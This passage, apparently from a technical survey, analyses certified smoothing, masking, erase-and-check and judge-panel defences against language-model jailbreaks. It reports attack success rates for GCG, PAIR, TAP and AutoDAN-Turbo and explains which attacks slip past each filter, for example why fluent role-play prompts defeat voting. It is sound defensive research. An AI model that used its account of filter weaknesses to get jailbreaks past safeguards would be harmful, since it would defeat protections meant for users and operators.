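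The likely explanation is that p was close to 0 for some prompts and much higher for others. Almost half of the PAIR prompts apparently got the model to comply with nearly every altered copy, and neither more copies nor a stricter vote would have stopped them. (The paper says that this version answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote goes to refusal. That would hand attackers the very response they wanted, which doesn't fit the low attack rates, so the tests presumably did something else.)

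### What the original certificate assumes

To guarantee a success rate in advance, the defender needs a value for p. Robey and colleagues derive one by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and succeeds otherwise. Under this assumption, p is the probability that a random alteration changes at least k suffix characters.

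For random swaps this is a counting problem. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the filter picks M characters to replace. The probability that exactly i of them lie in the suffix is

C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for all i from k upwards gives p, apart from a small correction for replacement characters that happen to match the originals. (The paper prints C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs. With its own average prompt lengths and 10 percent of characters altered, the printed version would put p below 0.0001.)

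The guarantee is only as good as the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it by changing different numbers of suffix characters and measuring how often the attacks still worked. They found no value of k at which success dropped to zero. Instead, it declined along a curve of the form ae^(−bk) + c. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the fitted curves are:

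- 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 for random swaps
- 0.165e^(−0.112k) + 0.043 for patches

One would expect an exponential curve if a suffix depends on a few critical characters and each change has some chance of hitting one of them. Swaps scatter their changes, so they hit a critical character sooner than a patch, which may miss them all. The attack success rate of PAIR prompts fell more slowly and levelled off higher, because a few wrong characters rarely change the meaning of a fluent text.

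Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the strict assumption with a weaker one. Once at least k suffix characters have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with probability at most r. (The paper writes ε for r and calls such a suffix "(k, ε)-unstable".) This gives a lower bound on p:

p ≥ (1 − r) × the probability that at least k altered characters lie in the suffix.

Setting r to 0 recovers the original certificate, apart from the correction for matching characters. The constant c in the fitted curve limits how small r can be. With swaps, the curve never falls below 1.3 percent, so no k can bring r down to 1 percent.

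### Are ten copies necessary?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organisation that runs Llama 2 and wants to block at least 95 percent of GCG attacks, so it accepts r = 0.05. The curve for swaps reaches that level at k = 5.49, which the organisation rounds up to 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the filter alters 10 percent of the prompt, or 24 characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are "typically sufficient".

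They are, but far fewer would do. On average, ten of the 24 altered characters fall in the suffix, and the counting formula gives a 97.8 percent chance that at least six do. The lower bound on p is thus 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. (It rises to about 0.95 if one also counts attacks that fail after fewer than six changes, using the fitted curve.) The binomial formula with p = 0.93 then gives the following success rates:

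| Copies | Chance of blocking the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

Two copies meet the 95 percent target. They do better than three because one refusal out of two is a tie, which blocks the prompt, while three copies need two refusals. The Hoeffding condition requires nine copies, so it greatly overstates the number needed when N is small.

The choice between swaps and patches matters more than the number of copies. With patches, the fitted curve doesn't reach 5 percent until 28 suffix characters have changed. The filter alters only 24 characters in total, so it can't offer this guarantee with patches.

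A larger problem is that the fitted curve averages over many suffixes, while the certificate needs the value of r for the particular suffix in the prompt. Suppose 5 percent of suffixes survive any alteration and the rest always fail after six changes. The average r is still 0.05, but ten copies would block only about 95 percent of attacks, not 99.998 percent. The PAIR results show that such differences between prompts can be large. Checking for them in GCG suffixes would require altering each suffix many times to see whether the same few keep succeeding.

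### Rewriting the prompt and adding noise to embeddings

SmoothLLM's successors are designed to raise p for attacks without making harmless prompts unreadable. SemanticSmooth, introduced by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaces random typing errors with rewriting. The language model itself transforms each copy in one of seven ways: correcting spelling, changing verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting.

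The best transformation depends on the attack. Spelling correction changes much of a GCG suffix but leaves a fluent PAIR prompt almost untouched, while summarizing can remove the fictional story that makes a PAIR prompt work. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the transformation for each prompt. They reward it when the model refuses a single transformed attack or correctly answers a single transformed harmless prompt. Training on single copies makes sense because, for a given N, the vote's success depends only on p.

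*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a filter that adds random noise to a prompt's embeddings instead of altering its text. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) inside the model. RESTA needs no judge. The model predicts the next token of the response from each of ten noisy copies, and the filter adds the most common prediction to all ten before the next vote. After 20 tokens, the model continues the response from the unaltered prompt without voting, because a response that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing.

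On Vicuna, RESTA reduced GCG's success rate from 94 to 9 percent, close to the 7 percent that Hase and colleagues measured for SmoothLLM, but RESTA harmed ordinary answers much less. An automated grader preferred the undefended model's answers to a set of reference answers 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for RESTA and 27.8 percent for SmoothLLM. PAIR still succeeded 50 percent of the time against RESTA with light noise and 30 percent of the time with heavier noise, which also lowered the preference rate to 50.3 percent.

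Voting on tokens, unlike voting on whole responses, may split the votes for refusal, because refusals can begin in several ways. If four copies propose "Sure", three "I" and three "Sorry", the response begins with "Sure" although six copies were about to refuse. All ten copies then continue from that word, so their later votes are no longer independent given the prompt alone.

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

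Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, a May 2026 method from Lin and colleagues, combines random alteration with rewriting. It damages each copy by inserting, replacing or deleting characters or words, then repairs it with one of SemanticSmooth's seven transformations, chosen either at random or by a trained network. The model responds to the repaired copies, and a judge labels the responses. If the majority vote is for refusal, the filter returns one of the refusals. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

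Lin and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't undo the damage, because the damage affects a few words while the repair rephrases the whole prompt. They also argue that the extra changes raise p, but they assume this in their mathematics instead of proving it, so the evidence for the method is its test results. The table below gives the results for Vicuna. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, and the last column gives accuracy on harmless instructions from a standard test.

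| Defence on Vicuna | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 25.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, trained choice | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, trained choice | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

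Against PAIR, choosing the transformation well matters more than adding the damage step. The trained network cuts PAIR's success from 36 to 20 percent, while the damage step cuts it only from 22 to 20 percent when both methods use trained networks. Every PAIR rate in the paper's main comparison is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests 50 test prompts, so the drop from 22 to 20 percent would be one prompt.

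Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing has a much clearer advantage over SmoothLLM on harmless requests. On Qwen2.5, a newer open model, accuracy fell from 61.6 to 31.3 percent with SmoothLLM but only to 58.0 percent with Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. On GPT-3.5, it fell from 63.2 to 44.0 percent with SmoothLLM and to 61.2 percent with Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. Part of this gain probably comes from answering the original prompt after a vote for compliance, whereas SmoothLLM returns its answer to a garbled copy. The paper reports only attack rates when it compares results with and without the repair step, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from repair and how much from answering the original prompt.

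Adding copies again helped little. Against GCG on Llama 2, attack success across the types of damage was at most 1.0 percent with two copies and at most 0.8 percent with ten. Two copies took 1.6 seconds per prompt, while ten took 7.7. Altering more of the prompt had a larger effect than adding copies, as expected if the main obstacle is a low p.

In adaptive evaluations, the attacker knows the defence and works against it directly. The measured benefit to the attacker ranges from none for GCG in the original SmoothLLM tests to an increase in success rate from 52 to 60 percent for PAIR against SmoothLLM on Vicuna.

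### Fluent attacks on newer models

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested these filters on six newer open models with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The prompts used role play, invented scenarios and similar framing, and had no strange suffix for the filters to disrupt. Without any filter, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The average compliance rate across the six models was 13.3 percent.

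SmoothLLM with ten copies raised the average to 15.2 percent, and semantic smoothing with seven copies raised it to 16.0 percent. Under semantic smoothing, the votes on each prompt tended towards all refusals or all compliance. A faithful rewrite of a harmful request is still harmful, so the model usually treats every copy alike and voting rarely changes the outcome.

The largest change was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the number of successful attacks from 24 to 38. Amplification of a low p explains only part of this increase. If the alterations had left every prompt's p unchanged, voting over ten copies could have multiplied the expected number of successful attacks by at most 1.23, from 24 to about 30. The rest must come from chance or from alterations that made refusal less likely. Pratap and colleagues favor the second explanation, and suggest that random typing errors disturb the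 surface patterns that a weakly trained model relies on to recognise harmful requests. The increase has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest among 30 combinations of model and filter, and the paper does not correct for multiple comparisons. Measuring how often Phi-4 refuses single altered copies of each prompt would show which explanation is right.

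## Filters that erase or mask parts of a prompt

SmoothLLM alters a few characters in each copy of a prompt, so every copy still contains most of the attacker's text. A filter can instead hide most of the prompt in each copy. An edited token then affects only the copies that include it, so the defender can calculate how many tokens an attacker must edit to corrupt most of the votes.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

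*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, splits each prompt into structural tokens and the user's text. The structural tokens are the operator's standing instructions and the chat-formatting markers. Users can't change these, and every sample keeps all of them. For each sample, the filter keeps k of the L user tokens, chosen at random without replacement, and masks the others.

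Masked tokens keep their positions in the prompt, but the model skips them when it computes attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. Deleting them instead would shift the positions of the remaining tokens, and replacing them with a placeholder would introduce a symbol that models of this kind were not trained on.

The model labels each sample as a refusal or as compliance, and the filter follows the majority. The filter also computes a 99.9 percent lower confidence bound on the true share of samples that would vote with the majority, and abstains unless this bound is above one half. At this confidence level, it needs at least ten samples to avoid abstaining, even if the vote is unanimous. With the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used for certification, the filter abstains only when the split is closer than about 50.5 to 49.5. They report no abstention rate,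 but their reported running time of about two seconds per prompt can hardly include 100,000 samples, so a deployed filter would presumably use far fewer and abstain more often.

An ordinary model performs poorly on prompts with most of their words missing. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tune Llama 3 on prompts with known safety labels, masking a different random share of the tokens each time, so that it learns to give the right label or refusal from fragments. They train on 80 percent of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and keep the rest for testing. The training is meant to raise the clean vote share, which is the share of samples that vote correctly when nobody has edited the prompt.

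With 70 percent of user tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. For TAP, an automated attack that produces fluent text, it fell from 68.9 to 0.8 percent. Accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 96.5 to 94.1 percent, compared with 74.3 percent under SmoothLLM. (Cheng and colleagues describe this as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but another of their tables gives 67.9 percent on MMLU for the same setting.)

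### From edited tokens to corrupted samples

Suppose a prompt has 100 user tokens, each sample keeps 10 of them, and an attacker has replaced r tokens. A sample is untouched if all ten of its tokens come from the 100 − r that the attacker left alone. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the probability of this:

ρ = C(100 − r, 10) / C(100, 10).

If r of a prompt's L user tokens are edited and each sample keeps k tokens, the fraction of samples with no edited tokens is C(L − r, k) / C(L, k). The rest count as corrupted.

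| Edited tokens r | Untouched samples | Correct votes guaranteed if the clean share is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 71% |
| 4 | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | 58% | 48% |
| 6 | 52% | 42% |
| 7 | 47% | 37% |

Each token appears in a tenth of all possible samples. Because some samples contain two or more edited tokens, corrupting more than half of the samples takes seven edits rather than five or six. A majority vote that tolerates corruption in nearly half its samples therefore tolerates edits to only 6 percent of the tokens, provided that every clean sample produces a correct vote.

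The last column of the table uses a guarantee that Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved for image classifiers. Draw the same random positions from the original prompt and from the edited one. If the positions miss every edit, the two samples are identical and get the same vote. The vote share can therefore change by at most 1 − ρ, the probability of hitting an edit. If the clean vote share is p, the majority decision is safe whenever

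p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

With p = 0.9, ρ must exceed 0.6, so the guarantee stops at four edits. In practice, a defender has to replace p with its lower confidence bound, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

The calculation assumes that a single edited token is enough to change a sample's vote. Real attacks are usually less effective. In Levine and Feizi's tests on images of handwritten digits, the guarantee covered changes to 8 pixels for the median image, while the attack they tried had to change 31 to succeed.

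The proof also compares prompts of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not inserted ones. Inserting one token near the start shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison would count most of them as edited.

### An error in the certificate

The certified radius is the largest number of edits for which the guarantee holds. Cheng and colleagues derive it from the same argument, but their theorem doesn't match their proof. Write p_A for the vote share of the winning label and p_B for the share of the other one. The proof correctly notes that an attack can take at most 1 − ρ from p_A and add at most 1 − ρ to p_B. The winner is therefore safe if

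p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ) = 2 − 2ρ.

The theorem requires only p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, and the published algorithm uses this weaker condition. With two labels, the condition in the proof is the same as Levine and Feizi's, while the one in the theorem reduces to p_A > 1 − ρ.

In the example with 100 tokens and a clean share of 0.9, the weaker condition would let the theorem certify 19 edits instead of four. After 19 edits, only 11 percent of samples are untouched. The condition guarantees that at least one possible sample is untouched and votes correctly, which isn't enough to ensure a correct majority.

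The next table compares Cheng and colleagues' reported median radii with the largest radius the corrected condition allows for a prompt of any length, even if every clean sample votes correctly.

| User tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
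| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70 percent of each prompt, and report that 73.5 percent of harmful prompts are certified against any five edits at that setting. Under the corrected condition, that setting can't certify against even one edit. The weaker condition can't explain all the reported radii either. With 70 percent kept, a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples gives a lower bound of about 0.99993, which would allow at most seven edits, but the reported average radius is 14.6.

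Cheng and colleagues show that a better proof alone cannot improve these numbers. A model might comply whenever it sees one particular token, and an attacker could then use that token to flip the result of every sample that contains an edit. Proving any larger radius would require an assumption that rules out such models.

RanMASK, an older method that masks random words in the same way to protect text classifiers, has results closer to the mathematical limit. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's median certified radius on news articles was five words with 90 percent of the words masked, where the limit is six. The measured attack success rates for Certified Semantic Smoothing don't depend on the theorem, so they are still evidence that the method stops the attacks tested.

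### How many tokens to keep

Keeping fewer tokens makes an edit less likely to appear in a sample, but it also gives the model less text to judge. If each sample keeps at least half the tokens, every token appears in at least half of all samples, and one edit may be enough to reverse the vote. If each sample keeps only one token out of 100, the vote could in theory tolerate 49 edits, but no model could recognise a harmful request from a single word.

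GCG suffixes are often about 20 tokens long. If 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens come from an attacker, a majority of samples will contain none of them only when each sample keeps at most three tokens. The guarantee is therefore impractical for attacks of ordinary length unless the prompt is much longer than the attacker's part of it.

The largest radius doesn't come from the smallest samples, because the clean vote share falls as tokens disappear. Levine and Feizi measured this on digit images with 784 pixels each:

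| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Abstentions | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | 5.65% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 1.81% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 0.45% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 0.16% | 4 pixels |

With five pixels, the classifier was wrong about most images, so there was usually no correct decision to certify. Beyond 45 pixels, accuracy still rose slowly, but each edited pixel appeared in more samples, so the certified radius shrank. Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a success for the attacker. For a safety filter, abstaining on a harmful prompt is safe if the system then returns nothing, but a user also gets no answer when the filter abstains on a harmless prompt.

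### Erase-and-check

An older method avoids the majority problem altogether. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check for attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. A safety filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The method erases the last token and checks the rest, then erases the last two tokens, and so on up to a maximum of d.
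3. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these d + 1 versions.

Suppose d = 20 and an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens. Erasing exactly 20 tokens recovers the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, erase-and-check flags the prompt, regardless of how the filter classifies the other versions. The attacker's text appears in 20 of the 21 versions, so the guarantee holds even though about 95 percent of the ensemble's members are corrupted. The quorum is one, so a single uncorrupted version is enough to prevent a miss. Erasing tokens systematically ensures that there is always such a version, which a random selection of masks wouldn't do.

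The guarantee is limited by the safety filter's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing Llama 2 to label prompts, and another by training DistilBERT, a much smaller language model. Llama 2 recognised 92 percent of the 520 plain requests in AdvBench as harmful, and DistilBERT recognised all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates under attack, for any suffix of up to d tokens, so Kumar and colleagues didn't need to run any attacks to obtain them.

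They also worked out what a majority vote over the same versions could certify. If the filter flags s versions of the clean prompt, the vote can certify suffixes of at most

min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)

tokens. For d = 20 that is at most ten tokens, and usually fewer. The harmful prompts in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so erasing even half that many can leave a fragment that no longer looks harmful. This lowers s and weakens a majority vote, but it doesn't matter under a quorum of one.

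The method can be extended to attacks that insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt or scatter single tokens throughout it. It then has to try erasing every possible block or set of tokens. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens missing. With DistilBERT, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for two.

Checking a random selection of the erased versions is faster but gives up the guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues checked only 30 percent of them, the DistilBERT filter still caught more than 90 percent of prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. For the longest suffixes, the selection included the original request less than a third of the time, so the filter must often have flagged a request with part of the suffix still attached. But they had optimised the suffixes only to get the whole prompt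 past the filter, and an attacker who also targeted the shortened versions might do better.

The guarantee holds only if the prompt still contains the original request word for word. If an attacker rewrites the request, erasing parts of the prompt cannot recover it. *SoK* (2026), a survey that also tests defences, found that erase-and-check lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama 3.1 from 34 to 21 percent. But PAIR's success rate rose from 22 to 28 percent and TAP's from 40 to 44 percent, so the method gave no protection against these two fluent attacks. Pratap and colleagues likewise found that erasing more of the prompt did not change the success rate of fluent jailbreaks.

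### False alarms over many checks

As with the panel of seven judges, a quorum of one lets false alarms accumulate. If 21 independent checks each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19 percent. For 100 checks it is 63 percent. Without independence, the rate for 21 checks can range from 1 percent, if all the checks err on the same prompts, to 21 percent, if no two err on the same prompt.

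This also explains why Certified Semantic Smoothing can't switch to a quorum of one to match its weaker condition. There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 tokens out of 100, too many for the filter to check. Even if it could check them all, it would almost certainly misclassify some harmless-looking prompt fragment as a threat.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, false alarms were far rarer than they would be if the filter's mistakes were independent. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 3 percent of safe prompts and DistilBERT about 2 percent. Even with up to six scattered tokens erased, which can mean thousands of checks per prompt, DistilBERT wrongly flagged about one of 120 safe prompts. The versions of a prompt share most of their words, so the filter tends to be right or wrong about all of them together. DistilBERT was also trained on shortened safe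 prompts, unlike Llama 2, whose accuracy fell noticeably as the number of checks grew.

Those safe prompts were easy, though. Kumar and colleagues generated them with ChatGPT, and typical examples concern solar energy or the life of Marie Curie. The survey used XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On Llama 3.1, erase-and-check raised the refusal rate for these prompts from 8.0 to 46.8 percent. On Qwen3.5, a newer and smaller model, it raised the rate only from 2.4 to 2.8 percent. Lin and colleagues describe the method as prone to refusing harmless requests, but these two results suggest that the problem depends heavily on the model.

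False alarms also accumulate when the members are different safeguards instead of versions of one prompt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna, any of which could stop a request. They tested the safeguards on 100 harmless prompts and counted every unanswered prompt as a refusal. Individually, the safeguards led to refusal rates between 8 and 39 percent. Together, 60 percent of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The figure would have been 81 percent if the refusals were independent, so the safeguards' mistakes overlapped.

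But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83 percent of the prompts. It refused every prompt that any safeguard had refused on its own, and 23 more that none had refused. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, one by adding instructions and the other by altering copies of the prompt, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone. The estimate that assumed independent refusals came close to the measured rate only because the overlap between safeguards and the interaction between these two happened to cancel out.

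## Panels of judges that give scores: PoLL and RoPoLL

The smoothing and erasing filters create their members by altering a prompt, whereas a panel of judges has fixed members. The best-known design is the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL). *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) proposed it as a cheaper alternative to a single large judge, which tends to favor its own answers.

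The PoLL panel had three small models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. When the judges marked answers right or wrong, the panel took the most common verdict. When they compared chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged the scores, because three judges often produced no clear majority.

The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 and agreed better with people. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the panel's Cohen's kappa with human annotators was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But the panel didn't always beat its best member. On HotpotQA, another question set, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and the panel 0.867.

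In a side experiment with PoLL, a single change to the shared prompt harmed two of the three judges, and the vote couldn't make up for it. All three judges received a prompt tuned for GPT-4. Haiku's kappa hardly changed, but Command R's fell from 0.73 to 0.69 and GPT-3.5's from about 0.73 to 0.51. The panel's kappa fell from 0.76 to 0.70, below Haiku's.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky objected to the averaging in *ROPOLL* (June 2026). They argue that real judges rarely fail by small random errors. A judge may give everything top marks, or return text that the software can't parse and records as a row of zeros. They describe such failures with Huber's contamination model and propose RoPoLL, which keeps the panel but replaces the mean with the geometric median.

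### The geometric median

Judges often return several scores for one response, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness. A judge's scores on d attributes then form a point in d-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points y₁, …, yₙ:

minimise ‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − yₙ‖.

With one attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a judge's influence on it grows with distance. Under the geometric median, a judge 100 points away affects the result no more than a judge 2 points away in the same direction.

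There is no general formula for the geometric median, but a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937 finds it step by step:

1. Start at the mean of the judges' points.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current point.
3. Move to the weighted mean of the judges' points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point barely moves.

A small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the current point coincides with a judge's scores. The whole calculation takes microseconds for a typical panel, while each judge takes seconds.

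Suppose three judges score a response from 0 to 4 for harm and for verbosity, and return (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 2). The mean is (2.67, 2). The third judge's scores are slightly farther from the mean than the other two judges' scores, so they get a lower weight, which raises the combined harm score to 2.76. Repeating the reweighting raises it to 2.80, then 2.83, and it settles at 2.85. The combined verbosity score stays at 2.

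The ordinary median of the three harm scores is 4. With a harm threshold of 3, the geometric median would miss this response, even though two of the three judges gave it the highest possible harm score, because those two disagreed about verbosity. If they had agreed on both attributes, the geometric median would have matched their scores exactly. A filter that uses the geometric median should therefore leave out attributes unrelated to safety.

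### What the error bound guarantees

The geometric median has the same breakdown point as the ordinary median for odd n, (n + 1)/(2n). How far it can move before it breaks down follows from a lemma by Stanislav Minsker in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013). Let α be the fraction of judges that are corrupted or badly mistaken, and suppose that all the others lie within a distance R of the true scores. If α is below one half, the geometric median lies within

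R · (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the true scores, wherever the remaining judges are. The factor in front of R is 1.01 when α is 10 percent, 1.11 at 30 percent, 1.34 at 40 percent and 3.6 at 49 percent. It grows without limit as α approaches one half.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the geometric median were farther from the truth than the bound allows. Seen from there, the accurate judges would all lie in nearly the same direction. A small step towards the truth would shorten the distance to each of them by more than α/(1 − α) times the length of the step, and would lengthen the distance to each of the other judges by at most the length of the step. Since there are (1 − α)n accurate judges and αn others, the total distance would shrink. But the geometric median is by definition the point where the total distance is smallest.

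When an odd panel has as many corrupted judges as it can tolerate, the factor equals (n + 1)/(2√n), which is 1.15 for three judges, 1.34 for five and about 5.1 for 101. With a single attribute, the factor is always 1 because the ordinary median stays within the range of the accurate scores.

Acharya and colleagues combine the lemma with an estimate of how far sound judges usually stray to get a bound that holds with a certain probability. The bound is of little use for the three-judge panels they recommend. With five attributes, a corruption rate of 10 percent and sound errors of typical size σ, the constants from their proof and a middling value of the one free parameter give an error of at most 13.5σ with a probability of at least 6 percent. No value of that parameter raises the guaranteed probability above 21 percent. If each attribute is scored from 0 to 4, no two sets of scores are more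 than 8.9 apart, so the 13.5σ bound also rules nothing out when σ exceeds about 0.66.

The bound also does not improve as the panel grows. Acharya and colleagues stated in their conference abstract that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but they call that claim incorrect in the full paper.

Part of this limit applies to every aggregation rule. If 30 percent of the outputs come from an arbitrary source and the sound judges' errors are normally distributed, two true scores about 1.1σ apart can produce the same distribution of judge outputs, so no rule could tell them apart, even with a million judges.

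### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

Acharya and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters on three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity. UltraFeedback has GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5 on four attributes. HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two responses, which the researchers turned into one score from −4 to 4.

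They formed four panels of three judges each. On each item, they replaced each judge's scores independently with probability r, which they varied from 0 to 50 percent. There were four kinds of replacement:

- zeros on every attribute, as after a parser failure
- inverted scores, so that 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes 1
- random extremes, with each attribute set to the bottom or top of the scale by a coin toss
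- unbounded scores, drawn from a distribution that often produces values far outside the scale

They measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference from the reference ratings.

The mean and the geometric median differed most with unbounded scores. At 40 percent corruption on HelpSteer 2, the mean had an RMSE of about 4,951 and the geometric median 9.2, a ratio of about 540. With random extremes at 30 percent corruption, a panel of three small models had an RMSE of about 1.45 using the mean and 1.18 using the geometric median, a 19 percent improvement. With zeros and inverted scores, the two rules stayed within 0.3 of each other. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1 percent higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4 percent.

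The paper's most prominent comparison is between the panel with an RMSE of 1.18, which has 38 billion parameters in total, and Mistral Large 3, a single model with 675 billion parameters and an RMSE of 1.55. But the large model's scores were corrupted on 30 percent of items, and it had no other judges to offset them. The same three small judges also beat it when their scores were combined with a plain mean.

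### How much depends on unbounded scores

The theoretical case against the mean is that its bias is "unbounded" under any positive corruption rate. If judge i is corrupted with probability αᵢ and then returns μᵢ on average, the mean's expected error is

(1/n) · Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y),

where y is the true score. To produce a bias of B, the proof corrupts one judge and moves its score nB/α away from the truth. For three judges, a rate of 10 percent and a bias of 4 points, that is 120 points away.

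A judge can't do that if the software clips its scores to the scale. With clipping, if every judge has the same corruption rate α, the bias is at most α times the length of the scale. For a rate of 10 percent on a scale from 0 to 4, that is 0.4 points. The paper notes that parsed scores lie within known limits, and in its released data for HelpSteer 2, the real judges' scores ranged from −1 to 4, at most one point outside the scale.

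Clipping would also change the 540-fold result. For a true score of 3, about 94 percent of the unbounded scores would become 0 or 4. They would then be much like random extremes, for which the measured gain was 19 percent. The geometric median's RMSE of 9.2 in the original test is also larger than the error of any answer on the scale, so always guessing the same score would have been more accurate.

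The remaining results modestly support the geometric median. The 19 percent gain is 0.27 points, and the paper treats differences of up to 0.3 points under zeros and inverted scores as a near-tie, though those come from a different panel.

### Does the coordinate-wise median fail?

A simpler alternative is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each attribute separately. Acharya and colleagues reject it based on an example with four judges. Three uncorrupted judges give scores near the true values (2.5, 2.5) on scales from 0 to 5, and a corrupted one returns (0, 5). They argue that a coordinate-wise rule would not detect anything unusual, because 0 and 5 are both possible scores.

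But a median doesn't have to recognise an outlier to resist it. The 0 is the lowest score on the first attribute and the 5 the highest on the second, so both medians stay within the range of the sound scores. The paper gives no exact values for the sound judges. Suppose they return (2.4, 2.6), (2.5, 2.4) and (2.6, 2.5). The results are then:

| Rule | Combined scores | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
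| Mean | (1.88, 3.13) | 0.88 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.45, 2.55) | 0.07 |
| Geometric median | (2.40, 2.60) | 0.14 |

The coordinate-wise median is the most accurate. With other sound scores the geometric median can win, but neither rule fails.

The experiments show an advantage for the geometric median under random extremes, likely because two of the three judges are sometimes corrupted at once. Suppose the true score is 2 on each of five attributes, the sound judge returns 2 on all of them, and the two corrupted judges return 0 or 4 at random. The corrupted judges agree on about half the attributes, and there the coordinate-wise median equals their extreme score. Its average squared error per attribute is 2.0, compared with 0.89 for the mean and about 0.63 for the geometric median. The geometric median does better because the corrupted judges usually deviate from the sound judge in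 different directions, so their effects partly cancel.

An adversary who controls two of three judges would make them return identical scores, and the geometric median would then equal those scores. So this advantage depends on the corrupted judges not coordinating. It also requires scores on several attributes, because with only one score, as on HelpSteer 3, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are the same rule.

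Acharya and colleagues also announce a comparison with the trimmed mean, but their benchmark results include only the mean and the two medians. The chart legends in the workshop version of their paper show that the trimmed mean was used in simulations with artificial judges. They object to the trimmed mean because the user has to decide how much to trim without knowing the corruption rate. With three judges, however, the only useful option is to drop one.

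### What three judges can tolerate

According to its abstract, RoPoLL tolerates corruption of up to half the panel, which means one judge in a panel of three. If each judge is corrupted independently with probability r, the probability that at least two of the three are corrupted is 3r² − 2r³.

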